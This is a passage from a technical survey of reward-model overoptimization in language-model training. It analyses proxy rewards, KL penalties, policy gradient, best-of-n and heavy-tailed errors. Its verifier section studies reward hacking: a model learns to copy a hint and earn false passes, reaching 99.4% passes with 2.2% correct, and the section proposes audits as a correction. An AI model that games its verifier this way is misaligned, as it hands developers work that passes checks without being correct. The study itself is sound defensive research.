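Some of these losses also tolerate random labelling errors. A loss ℓ(z), where z is the score of the preferred response minus that of the other one, is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals a constant K. If a share ε of the labels is flipped at random, the expected loss becomes

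(1 − ε) · ℓ(z) + ε · ℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε) · ℓ(z) + εK.

For any ε below 50%, this has the same minimum as before. The usual logistic loss doesn't have this property, but unlike symmetric losses, it can recover the sizes of reward differences if the Bradley-Terry model holds. The ramp loss, for example, is symmetric and treats every gap of at least 1 in the right direction as equally good.

Nishimori and colleagues tested symmetric and non-symmetric losses on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit has the higher reward. With 40% of the labels flipped, the ramp loss, which is symmetric, ordered 70.8% of test pairs correctly, and the logistic loss, which is not, ordered 58.3% correctly. In a language-model test, also with 40% of labels flipped, a symmetric version of DPO won 60.7% of comparisons with reference responses, against 55.5% for ordinary DPO. With no labels flipped, the win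 rates were 63.3% and 60.3%.

### The true value as the penalty weakens

Nishimori and colleagues compare each trained policy with the reference policy. For a rank-preserving proxy and a single-step choice, a short calculation gives the stronger result that the true value never falls as the penalty weakens. Let s = 1/λ, so that s grows as the penalty weakens, and let π_s be the best policy at that penalty strength.

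1. The probability π_s(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(s · P(y)). As s grows, it changes at the rate π_s(y) · (P(y) − E_s[P]), where E_s is the average under the current policy. Responses that score above the current average gain probability, and the others lose it.
2. Multiplying each rate by the response's true reward and adding them up gives the change in true value:

dE_s[T]/ds = E_s[T · P] − E_s[T] · E_s[P] = Cov_s(T, P).

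3. This covariance is half the average of (T(y) − T(y′)) · (P(y) − P(y′)) over two independent draws from the current policy. If the proxy is rank-preserving, this product is never negative.

The table shows the path in the example. The covariance at the start is 2.44.

| λ | A | B | C | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (reference policy) | 10% | 80% | 10% | 1.80 | 8.20 |
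| 10 | 21.6% | 70.4% | 8.0% | 2.87 | 8.50 |
| 5 | 40.7% | 53.8% | 5.5% | 4.61 | 8.91 |
| 2 | 91.3% | 8.1% | 0.6% | 9.21 | 9.86 |

The set of all policies still contains reversals. For example, the proxy ranks an even gamble between A and C above a certain B, but the true reward does not. Training can't move from near-certain B toward that gamble along this path, because it would have to make C more likely relative to B, and the reweighting always makes C less likely relative to B. Each policy on the path is at least as likely as the policies before it to reach any given level, so the path never moves from the better policy in a reversed pair to the worse one.

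The same formula applies when the orders disagree. The proxy value rises at a rate equal to the proxy reward's variance under the current policy, so the true gain per unit of proxy gain is Cov_s(T, P)/Var_s(P). This ratio is the slope from regressing the true reward on the proxy, and it changes with the policy. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) applies this kind of identity to a changing distribution of inputs. In that setting, if the covariance with the proxy is positive while the covariance with the true reward is zero or negative, the proxy value rises and the true value stalls or falls.

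The result requires a policy that can adjust each response's probability separately, and training that finds the best policy for each λ. It also requires that the rewards be assigned to the responses themselves. If the agent chooses between two actions, one that guarantees B and one that gambles between A and C, it can change the probability of each action but not the odds within the gamble, so the original problem returns.

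### Plain policy gradient can lower the true value

Developers usually can't calculate the best KL-regularized policy directly, so they use policy gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust the model's parameters in the direction that raises the proxy value fastest. In the simplest version, each response y has its own parameter θ(y), called a logit, and the probability of y is proportional to exp(θ(y)).

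A response's *advantage* is its score minus the policy's average score. Policy gradient changes each logit at a rate of π(y) times the proxy advantage. A logit's effect on the true value is π(y) times the true advantage, so the true value changes at the rate

Σ π(y)² · (true advantage of y) · (proxy advantage of y).

The covariance is the same sum without the square. This worked calculation shows the difference for the reference policy, with no KL penalty:

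| Response | Probability | True advantage | Proxy advantage | Term in the covariance | Term in policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1.8 | 8.2 | 1.48 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.51 | −0.41 |
| C | 0.1 | −8.2 | −1.8 | 1.48 | 0.15 |
| **Sum** | | | | **2.44** | **−0.11** |

The true value falls at first, even though the proxy ranks all three responses correctly. Squaring the probabilities gives most of the weight to B, which is above average under the true reward but below average under the proxy. The method also updates common responses faster, so B's logit falls at a rate of 0.64 and C's at 0.18. C therefore becomes more likely relative to B, although both rewards rank B higher.

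In a numerical solution of these equations, the true value dips from 8.20 to about 8.18, then recovers and approaches 10. Along the way, C's probability rises from 10% to about 11.5%. The loss is tiny, but its size depends on how bad C is. If C had a true reward of −1,000, the ranking and the path would be the same, but the true value would drop by about 15 before recovering.

A variant called natural policy gradient avoids the dip. When each response has its own logit, each update adds a multiple of the response's score to that logit, so the policy follows the exponential reweighting path exactly. Razin and colleagues note that this method is impractical for large language models because it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. For ordinary policy gradient with a KL penalty, Nishimori and colleagues' theorem covers the best regularized policy, but not the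 policies that training passes through before reaching it.

Language models also can't adjust each response separately. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple version of this restriction, in which each logit is a weighted sum of a few features of the response. The paper gives conditions for finding the best response when training directly on the true reward. Ordinary policy gradient is guaranteed to find it if some weighted sum of the features ranks all responses correctly and the features meet a further condition. Natural policy gradient is guaranteed to find it if and only if the least-squares fit of the rewards to the features ranks the best response first.

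In one of the paper's examples, four responses have rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6 and two features each. One choice of weights puts the responses in the correct order, with logits of 3, 2, −1 and −6, and ordinary policy gradient finds the best response. But the least-squares fit gives −0.6, 3.6, −1.8 and 1.2, so natural policy gradient settles on the second-best response. In another example, the least-squares fit puts the best response first, but no weights give the correct order. Natural policy gradient then succeeds, while ordinary policy gradient, from the starting point tested, gets stuck on the second-best response. The fitting errors are almost the same in both examples (14.6 and 14.3), so the error doesn't predict which method works.

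### A correct ranking can train slowly

Policy gradient also depends on how far apart the scores are. In the simple version with one logit per response, the proxy value rises at the rate Σ π(y)² · (proxy advantage)². This is at most the variance of the proxy scores under the current policy, because squaring a probability never makes it larger. If the policy's likely responses all get nearly the same score, the proxy value rises slowly, even if the scores rank those responses correctly.

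Razin and colleagues call this quantity *reward variance* and prove a similar result for general language models. The time needed for any reward, proxy or true, to rise by a fixed amount is at least proportional to (reward variance)^(−1/3), where the variance is measured for the initial policy and averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound also depends on how strongly the model's outputs respond to its parameters. The proof shows that the higher derivatives are small as well as the gradient, because a gradient that starts small could otherwise grow quickly.

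Their second theorem compares two reward models, for policies with one logit per response. One ranks every pair correctly but gives nearly equal scores to all likely responses, so training with it can take arbitrarily long to reach a chosen gain in true reward. The other scores one response far above the rest and ranks almost all other pairs incorrectly, but that response is good enough to provide the gain. This model's ranking accuracy is at most 2 divided by the number of responses, or 0.2% for 1,000 responses. Training with it still reaches the gain in time at most proportional to 1/π₀(y), where y is the good response.

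This result shows only that such cases exist, and Razin and colleagues stress that accurate reward models are not inherently bad for training. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly.

They tested the idea by training a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using ArmoRM, a high-quality reward model, as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of comparisons, some between responses from the initial policy and some between those from other models in the UltraFeedback dataset. They also built a proxy with perfect accuracy and low variance by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order. The table leaves out two of the mixtures.

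| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the initial policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy from the initial policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy from an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy from UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

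The compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one proxy worked better than training directly on the true reward. This advantage didn't last, because with longer training on a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes declined. More accurate reward models tended to reach a given true reward with less KL divergence.

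After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy on the initial policy's responses was −0.28, but the comparison included a perfectly accurate model built to have low variance, so this doesn't mean that accuracy usually hurts.

A reward model can also separate one policy's likely responses well and another's poorly, so which of two reward models is better can depend on the initial policy. Razin and colleagues prove this and also found it in experiments with public reward models and several language models. One reward model had the highest variance for every initial policy and produced the largest proxy gains, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest true gains.

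Multiplying all scores by 10 would multiply the variance by 100, but it would also amplify the noise in gradients estimated from samples. In preliminary experiments, rescaling didn't change the trends. Razin and colleagues leave open how best to raise the variance. None of this affects best-of-n, which picks the same response under the compressed reward as under the true reward.

### Reshaping the scores

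Because KL-regularized training is sensitive to sizes, developers can change its result by reshaping the scores, even without changing any rankings. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed replacing each score r with

log(1/(1 + exp(−(r − r_ref)))),

where r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the expression inside the logarithm is the probability that annotators prefer the response to the reference. The new score rises almost linearly below the reference and flattens out above it.

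Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. With λ = 1, training on the raw scores multiplies the second response's probability, relative to the first, by about 10. With the transformed scores, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. Wang and colleagues argue that people would hardly notice the difference between two such responses if the reference is already good, and that a learned reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

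The transformation also changes how several rewards combine. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on each of helpfulness and harmlessness, and another does so 99% of the time on one and 45% on the other. Their raw scores have the same sum. The transformed scores are logarithms of these probabilities, so adding them corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, which favors the first response by a factor of 0.81/0.4455, or about 1.8. If judgments of the two qualities are independent for a given response, each product is the probability that the response beats the reference on both.

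In the 2024 experiments with a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model, the transformed rewards gave better results at a given KL divergence. The raw sum usually did worse on either helpfulness or harmlessness, and its performance declined when the policy moved far from its starting point. For a single reward, the transformation would not have affected best-of-n.

GRPO draws a group of responses to each prompt, then normalizes each score by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Replacing each score x with ax + b, where a > 0, therefore doesn't change the updates, even if a and b differ between prompts. This normalization removes differences in units between prompts, but it also removes real differences in importance. In the earlier two-prompt example, GRPO would treat a true gain of 1 on one prompt as equal to a true gain of 10 on the other.

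Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026), in *ODRPO*, go further and discard the numbers attached to quality levels. They consider language models that grade responses from 1 to 10, sometimes inconsistently. They had one model grade eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts 16 times. The median agreement among the 16 rankings was 0.614, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement).

ODRPO turns each grade into ten yes-or-no questions: is the response at least a 1, at least a 2, and so on. It calculates a separate advantage for each question and adds them up. In its GRPO-like version, the advantage at level k is

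The value for level k is 1 if the grade is at least k and 0 otherwise, with the share of the group that reaches k subtracted in both cases and the result divided by the standard deviation at level k.

Renaming the top grade from 10 to 100 would change GRPO's updates but not this method's, because the number of levels would stay the same. The method still has to set the size of each step up the scale. It does this using the group's results, so a level that one in eight responses reaches counts for more than a level that half reach. Patel and colleagues add optional weights that favor levels near the current policy's ability.

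The ODRPO paper argues that its method stops one unreliable grade from distorting the update for the whole group. This is true of small errors, which affect only one or two levels, but less so of large ones. Suppose a group has one grade of 2, six grades of 5 and one grade of 9. If the grader had given 6 instead of 9, the advantage for the six middle responses would have changed sign under both methods, from −0.07 to +0.23 with GRPO and from −0.38 to +0.76 with ODRPO's unweighted formula.

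In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, the two weighted versions of ODRPO raised the average score on three benchmarks by 1.2% and 2.5% relative to GRPO. The gains over another method, MaxRL, were larger, though one version scored lower than MaxRL at following instructions.

### Verifiers that pass wrong answers

For tasks such as mathematics and coding, developers often use an automatic check, or *verifier*, that scores a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. Having only two scores avoids the problem of sizes. But a verifier can pass wrong answers, such as code that passes the available tests but fails on other inputs. These false passes get the same score as correct answers, so the verifier is not rank-preserving.

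Exponential reweighting works well despite this error. Correct answers and false passes both score 1, so their probabilities grow by the same factor. The share of passes that are false stays the same, and correctness rises along with the pass rate. Best-of-n has the same effect if it breaks ties at random.

Policy gradient can behave differently. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, distinguish two things that can go wrong: the share of passes that are false can grow, and correctness can fall. If p is the pass rate and q is the false share, the probability of a correct answer is p(1 − q). It falls when

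p · (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of increase of p).

The false share can therefore grow while correctness improves, as long as the pass rate rises fast enough. The table gives an example calculation for a policy with one correct answer, one false pass and one fail, each with its own logit. The changes shown are rates at the start of training.

| Correct | False pass | Fail | Change in correct | Change in false passes | False share of passes |
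|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% | +0.032 | +0.007 | Falls |
| 30% | 50% | 20% | +0.007 | +0.032 | Rises |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | −0.005 | +0.019 | Rises |

The pass rate rises in all three rows. In the second row, correctness rises too, although a growing share of the passes is false. Correctness falls only in the last row.

When responses share parameters, the outcome depends on how an update for one kind of response affects the others. Let g_C, g_F and g_N be the directions in parameter space that raise the log-probabilities of correct answers, false passes and fails fastest. Moya and colleagues prove that the false share grows if and only if

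(g_F − g_C) · (g_C − g_N) + q · |g_F − g_C|² > 0.

The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct answers over fails also favors false passes over correct answers. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so false passes can reinforce themselves, but a negative enough first term can still reverse the growth.

Training data from the verifier can't show whether some passes are false. Moya and colleagues consider two possible worlds with the same verifier, one where every pass is correct and one where some are false. The prompts, responses, scores and updates have the same distribution in both, so no monitor based only on this record can tell the two worlds apart. For the same reason, no correction based only on the record is guaranteed to reduce false passes without also reducing correct answers. Developers need outside information about which passes are correct.

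Their proposed correction uses audits to check whether selected passes are really correct. It pushes probability away from the false passes that the audits find, but removes the part of this push that would change how fast the pass rate rises. Any probability the correction takes from false passes therefore goes to correct answers. The guarantee assumes that the audits cover all the false passes the policy produces, that the correction is strong enough, and that the verifier never fails a correct answer.

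In one test, a language model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and the right last two digits, so copying the hint earned a false pass. The model first trained on examples that were 30% correct, 30% false passes and 40% fails. After GRPO training, 99.4% of its answers to test prompts passed but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every pass, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. The model had only 0.5 billion parameters and the hint made false passes unusually easy, so the size of the collapse may be different on ordinary coding or mathematics tasks.

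## Errors at the top of the ranking and in the tails

Optimization concentrates on the responses that the proxy scores highest, so one error there can do more damage than thousands of errors elsewhere. Suppose that the reference policy gives 1,000 responses with equal probability, and that their true rewards run evenly from 0 to 1. Two proxies make different mistakes:

- The *top-error proxy* ranks everything correctly except the worst response, which it puts first.
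- The *bottom-error proxy* ranks the better half correctly but reverses the order of the worse half.

The top-error proxy misorders only the 999 pairs that include the worst response, or 0.2% of all 499,500 pairs, so its Kendall's tau (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order) is 0.996. The bottom-error proxy misorders about 25% of pairs, so its tau is only about 0.5. But an optimizer that always picks the highest-scoring response gets the worst response under the top-error proxy and the best one under the bottom-error proxy.

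### How best-of-n sampling rises and falls

Best-of-n sampling, which depends only on ranks, shows how the damage grows. Under the top-error proxy, it returns the worst response whenever that response is among the n draws. The chance of avoiding it is 0.999ⁿ, and the best of n other draws has an average true reward of about n/(n + 1). The expected true reward is therefore about

0.999ⁿ · n/(n + 1).

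| Draws | Perfect proxy | Top-error proxy | Bottom-error proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 31 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |

Each extra draw improves the best of the other responses by a smaller amount, about 0.17 for the second draw and about 0.0001 for the 101st. But each draw also raises the risk of drawing the worst response, at first by about 0.1 percentage points, and drawing it loses nearly all the true reward. The two effects balance near n = 31, where the average true reward peaks. If a share ε of responses is wrongly ranked at the top, the peak comes at about 1/√ε draws, so making the error 100 times rarer moves the peak to only ten times as many draws.

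The bottom-error proxy does harm only if all n draws come from the worse half, which happens with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With up to six draws, the top-error proxy is slightly better. In this example, the share of correctly ordered pairs is therefore a reasonable guide when optimization is weak but a very bad one when it is strong.

### Exponential weight on the highest scores

KL-regularized training has the same emphasis. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, consider proxies that use the same set of scores as the true reward but attach some of them to the wrong responses. If true rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, all such proxies lead to the same KL divergence at a given penalty strength λ. The expected true reward is

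∫₀¹ T(u) · exp(u/λ) du / (λ · (exp(1/λ) − 1)),

where T(u) is the true reward of the response with proxy score u. At λ = 0.1, the top tenth of the proxy's ranking has 63% of the weight and the bottom half has 0.7%.

Even a proxy that misorders most pairs can work well. Suppose it ranks the best 10% of responses correctly and reverses the other 90%. It then misorders 81% of pairs, and its Kendall's tau is −0.62. As the penalty weight λ decreases, the true value first falls from 0.5 to about 0.45, then rises to 0.64 at λ = 0.1 and 0.974 at λ = 0.02, where a perfect proxy would reach 0.980.

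*Chasing the Tail* concludes that overoptimization comes mainly from inaccuracy among high-reward responses. The formula puts the weight on responses with high *proxy* rewards, which may not be good. The top-error proxy's only error is that it overrates the worst response, so a test set of excellent responses would not reveal it.

The paper's remedy is a rubric, a weighted list of criteria that a language model checks. Another model compares two of the best available responses and adds criteria that distinguish them. In the health domain, refining rubrics on several diverse pairs of strong responses raised the trained model's win rate against a stronger model from 21.7% to 34.4%. Models trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined, and refining the rubrics delayed this decline. The same language model wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, but scores on a separate medical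 benchmark rose too, from 0.300 to 0.351.

### Regret that grows while the win rate approaches 1

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the regret of best-of-n sampling for any proxy with a given mean squared error under the reference policy. Up to constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

C/n + √(n · mean squared error),

where C measures how rarely the reference policy produces the responses of the policy we compare with. The C/n term shrinks because more draws are more likely to include a good response. The other term follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz bound in the section on sampled behavior. Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as before, so 1 + χ² is at most n.

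If the top-error proxy gives the worst response a score just above 1 and every other response its true reward, its mean squared error is about 0.001. The growing term is 0.1 for 10 draws and 1 for 1,000 draws. The actual loss compared with a perfect proxy is smaller (0.01 and 0.63), but Huang and colleagues construct cases where the regret grows like √n, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that best-of-n, even with the best choice of n, can't always match the lowest regret that other methods achieve. If the root mean squared error is 0.001, the best regret guarantee for best-of-n is of order 0.01, while the best possible for any method is of order 0.001.

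A win rate judged by the proxy does not reveal these errors. Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026) point out in *Privacy Without Regret* that best-of-n beats the reference policy in n/(n + 1) of comparisons when the proxy is the judge. With best-of-1,000 under the top-error proxy, the win rate is 99.9%, but the true value is 0.37, below the reference policy's 0.5.

Huang and colleagues propose setting the strength of optimization independently of the number of draws. Their method accepts a response with probability proportional to max(0, score − threshold), where a parameter β controls the threshold. With β = 0.02, the threshold in our example is about 0.8. The method then returns the worst response 1% of the time, and the true value is about 0.92, however many responses we draw. Jain and colleagues add random noise to the scores before choosing the response with the highest score. The noise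 was originally meant to protect the privacy of the people whose preferences trained the reward model, but it also limits overoptimization, because with many draws it gives the same policy as a KL penalty.

Both fixes use the sizes of the scores, so unlike best-of-n, they can be affected by score changes that preserve the ranking. If the top-error proxy gave the worst response a score of 10, which changes no ranks, Huang and colleagues' method with the same β would produce that response 46% of the time.

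### Heavy-tailed errors and KL divergence

A KL penalty prevents a policy from exploiting the proxy's errors only if the policy must change a lot to do so. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that this condition fails if extreme errors are common enough. They write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A variable is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than exp(−at) as t grows, for every a > 0, and light-tailed otherwise.

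If the proxy reward U is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high proxy value and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. The proof constructs such a policy by raising the probability that U exceeds a high threshold t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the proxy value. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P(U > t)), which approaches zero as t increases because the logarithm grows more slowly than t for a heavy tail.

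The table shows this for c = 10 and a proxy with P(U > t) = 1/t³ for t > 1. The last column gives the Rényi divergence of order 2, which is log(1 + χ²).

| Threshold t | Old probability of exceeding t | New probability | Gain in proxy value | KL divergence | Rényi divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 | 16.1 |
| 10 million | 10⁻²¹ | 0.0001% | 15 | 0.00003 | 20.7 |

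If the tail were exponential, with P(U > t) = exp(−t), the same change would cost about 10 in KL divergence at every threshold.

The policies in the table barely raise the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward is light-tailed, its average under a policy stays close to its average under the reference policy when the KL divergence between the two is small. The proxy value can therefore grow without limit while the true value ends up no higher than under the reference policy, which they call *catastrophic Goodhart*. The theorem also applies to language models because a model can match any reweighting of complete responses by adjusting its next-word probabilities. Real models have finitely many responses, so their rewards can't strictly be heavy-tailed, but a large enough range of scores has a similar effect.

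The theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues concede that training may find different ones. They think the failure is likely when developers fix the KL divergence at a target, because a policy can then raise the proxy value by making its rare exploits more extreme.

The table's last column suggests limiting the Rényi divergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that this keeps the gain in reward finite for a family of heavy-tailed distributions. They also bound how fast the highest of n scores can grow. If tails shrink like exp(−t^θ), the expected maximum grows like (log n)^(1/θ). Going from 10 to 1,000 draws triples log n, so the expected maximum grows by a factor of about 1.7 for θ = 2, as with a normal distribution, but by a factor of 9 for θ = ½.

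### Whether the error depends on the true reward

If the error is independent of the true reward, light-tailed errors are much less harmful. The exponential reweighting under a KL penalty splits into two factors:

exp((V + X)/λ) = exp(V/λ) · exp(X/λ).

When the error is independent of V, its factor has the same average at every level of V. Training on the proxy therefore gives the same true value as training on the true reward at the same λ, and the error only adds to the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true value then grows without limit as the penalty weakens, if V has no upper bound. Strictly, this requires tails thinner than exponential, because otherwise no best policy exists once λ is small enough.

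The paper finds the same divide without a KL penalty, when an optimizer draws from responses that score above a threshold t, much as best-of-n does. If the error X is independent of the true reward V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward returns to the reference policy's average as t rises. This happens because a very high score almost always comes from a huge error, which carries no information about V. If X's tail is thin enough and V is unbounded, the average true reward keeps rising with t.

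The top-error proxy does worse because its error depends on the true reward. If it had overrated a random response instead of the worst one, full optimization would give an average true reward of 0.5, the same as the reference policy's. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes these outcomes as a *weak* Goodhart's law, where further optimization is useless, and a *strong* one, where it is harmful.

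Dependence between the error and the true reward can also break the guarantee for light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues let the true reward V be normal with variance 1, and the error X be normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of V, but the highest proxy scores come from responses with mediocre true rewards. Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limit of the average true reward as the proxy threshold rises. The limit is actually 1, because a higher V still helps a response with V between −1 and 1 pass the threshold. The average true reward still stops growing.

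Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence more generally. If the true reward and the error are jointly normal with mean zero, variances a and b and covariance c, the average true reward of responses scoring above m approaches

m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

This keeps rising with m if a is greater than b, whatever the covariance, even though the correlation between the proxy and the true reward among these responses falls to zero. A vanishing correlation among the top responses therefore doesn't prove that further optimization does harm.

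In their heavy-tailed example, by contrast, the average true reward falls toward zero at high proxy scores. The true reward averages 1 overall, and large errors are more likely when it is small. In one version, the chance of an error above x is 1/x², and the average true reward given such an error is also 1/x². Responses that score above 10 then have an average true reward of about 0.01. Making the error's tail lighter makes the true reward fall faster as the score rises, so we can't predict the harm from the weight of the tail alone.

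Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of two open reward models. On 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the scores of Starling 7B-alpha looked roughly normal. On random text, the other model looked light-tailed, and the evidence about Starling's tails was ambiguous. They then searched for text that Starling overrates. The highest-scoring text they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model was so unlikely to write it that using it 1% of the time would raise KL divergence by 13.35 and average reward by only about 0.02.

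This is evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those models, though the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts and the tests measured the scores rather than the errors. Light tails do not explain why true reward declined in experiments such as those in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments depended on the true reward.

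### The same order with different tails

A strictly increasing relabelling of the scores keeps every rank but can turn a heavy tail into a light one. This can determine whether a best KL-regularized policy exists, because one exists only if the average of exp(score/λ) under the reference policy is finite. The proxy U with P(U > t) = 1/t³ fails this condition for every λ > 0, but a relabelled version with a light enough tail meets it.

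| Score | Tail | Penalty strengths with a best policy |
|---|---|---|
| U | Heavy | None |
| log U | Exponential | λ > 1/3 |
| U/(1 + U) | Bounded by 1 | All |

Best-of-n picks the same response under all three. KL-regularized training has a well-defined result at every penalty strength only under the bounded score.

The effect is just as strong with finitely many responses. At λ = 1, if the top-error proxy gives the worst response a score just above 1, the optimized policy produces that response 0.16% of the time and has a true value of 0.58. If the score is 10, the policy produces it 93% of the time and has a true value of 0.04. Both proxies rank the responses identically, so no measure of rank agreement can distinguish them.

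Bounding the scores limits the damage at a given λ, but the worst response stays at the top of the proxy's ranking and comes to dominate the policy's outputs as the penalty weakens. Bounding can also remove important information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, whose true reward is heavy-tailed. If developers clip its profits and losses to a fixed range, all losses beyond that range receive the same reward, so the system has no incentive to avoid the larger ones.

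### The argument for averaging reward models

How much true value does a particular error cost? Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact formula for the true value lost by training on a proxy instead of the true reward at the same λ. If N is the proxy reward minus the true reward T, we can rearrange their formula as

loss = −Cov*(T, exp(N/λ)) / E*[exp(N/λ)],

where the star means that we average over the policy trained on the true reward. The loss is positive if the proxy tends to overrate that policy's worse responses. It is zero if the error is independent of the true reward, and negative if the proxy overrates the better responses. For example, a proxy that doubles the true reward acts like a weaker penalty, which raises the true value. A larger error therefore doesn't always mean a larger loss.

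It does allow a larger loss in the worst case. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss is at most

(W/λ) · (standard deviation of T) · √(mean squared error),

where the last two factors refer to the reference policy and W is the largest factor by which the reweighting can raise a response's probability. For the top-error proxy with a score just above 1, this gives about 0.014 at λ = 1 and 0.91 at λ = 0.1. The actual losses are about 0.001 and 0.009, so the bound is loose, and it becomes uninformative as the penalty weakens.

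The bound supports using ensembles, which combine several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) had already reported that they help in experiments. If n reward models have independent errors that average zero for every response, averaging their scores partly cancels the errors and cuts the mean squared error to 1/n of a single model's. The bound on the loss in true value then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

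Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1, and each of ten reward models overrates a different response by 1. Averaging the scores reduces each error to 0.1, so the top-ranked response has a true reward of at least 0.9. But if all ten models rank the worst response first, their average does too. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave such systematic errors to future work.

Missing comparisons can also cause large errors. If annotators never compare refusals with helpful answers, a reward model can put all the refusals at the top of the ranking without raising its training loss. Averaging several reward models fixes this only if their scores for refusals as a group happen to center on the right value.

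A more cautious way to combine the models is to penalize disagreement. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives the score

−β · log E[exp(−r/β)],

where the average is over the plausible rewards r for a response, and a smaller β means more caution. Suppose that ten models all give one response 0.9, while nine give another response 0 and the tenth gives it 10. The plain averages are 0.9 and 1.0, so the disputed response wins. With β = 1, the cautious scores are 0.9 and 0.11. This protects against one model's extreme error, but if all the models share the error there is no disagreement to penalize.

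### Features that every proxy leaves out

Reward models are especially likely to share an error if they all omit the same thing that matters. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth analyzes when such an omission makes full optimization harmful. He uses a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which the world has several features, each with a lowest possible level. Increasing any feature uses up limited resources, and the proxy rises with some features but does not depend on the rest.

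Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that fully optimizing a proxy pushes every feature it ignores to its lowest level. If one of these features were above its minimum, the optimizer could reduce it and use the freed resources for something the proxy counts. This isn't always harmful, since the ignored features might matter little.

Neth's condition for harm, *Actual Balance*, requires that the proxy ignore some feature that starts above its lowest level, and that every achievable state with that feature at its lowest level be worse than the starting state. Suppose that the true reward is x + y, the proxy is x, and resources allow any non-negative x and y with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Fully optimizing the proxy leads to about x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a true reward of about 4.25. This is a loss for someone who starts at x = y = 3, with a true reward of 6, but a small gain for someone who starts at x = y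 = 2, with a true reward of 4.

Actual Balance depends only on which states are better than others, so a strictly increasing transformation of the true reward never changes whether it holds. Such a transformation can break Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own condition, because that condition fails for any true reward with a lower limit, and we can give any reward a lower limit without changing its order. Neth's result needs only the order because his model mostly leaves out chance and compares a definite starting state with a definite final one. The result describes only the end of optimization, so developers can't use it to work out how far they can optimize before the true reward starts to fall.

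## Experiments in which the proxy score rises and the true score falls

To observe a fall in true reward, experimenters have to measure true reward, which developers usually can't do. Researchers have substituted a larger reward model for people, written the true reward themselves, used tasks with known answers, or relied on stronger judges. Each substitute limits what they can conclude from a fall in its score.

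### The gold-model design

Human judgments are expensive, and tracing a whole optimization curve takes a great many of them. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model. Their experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* has four steps:

1. A language model writes two responses to each prompt.
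2. The gold model scores both, and the response with the higher score counts as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of them reserved for testing.
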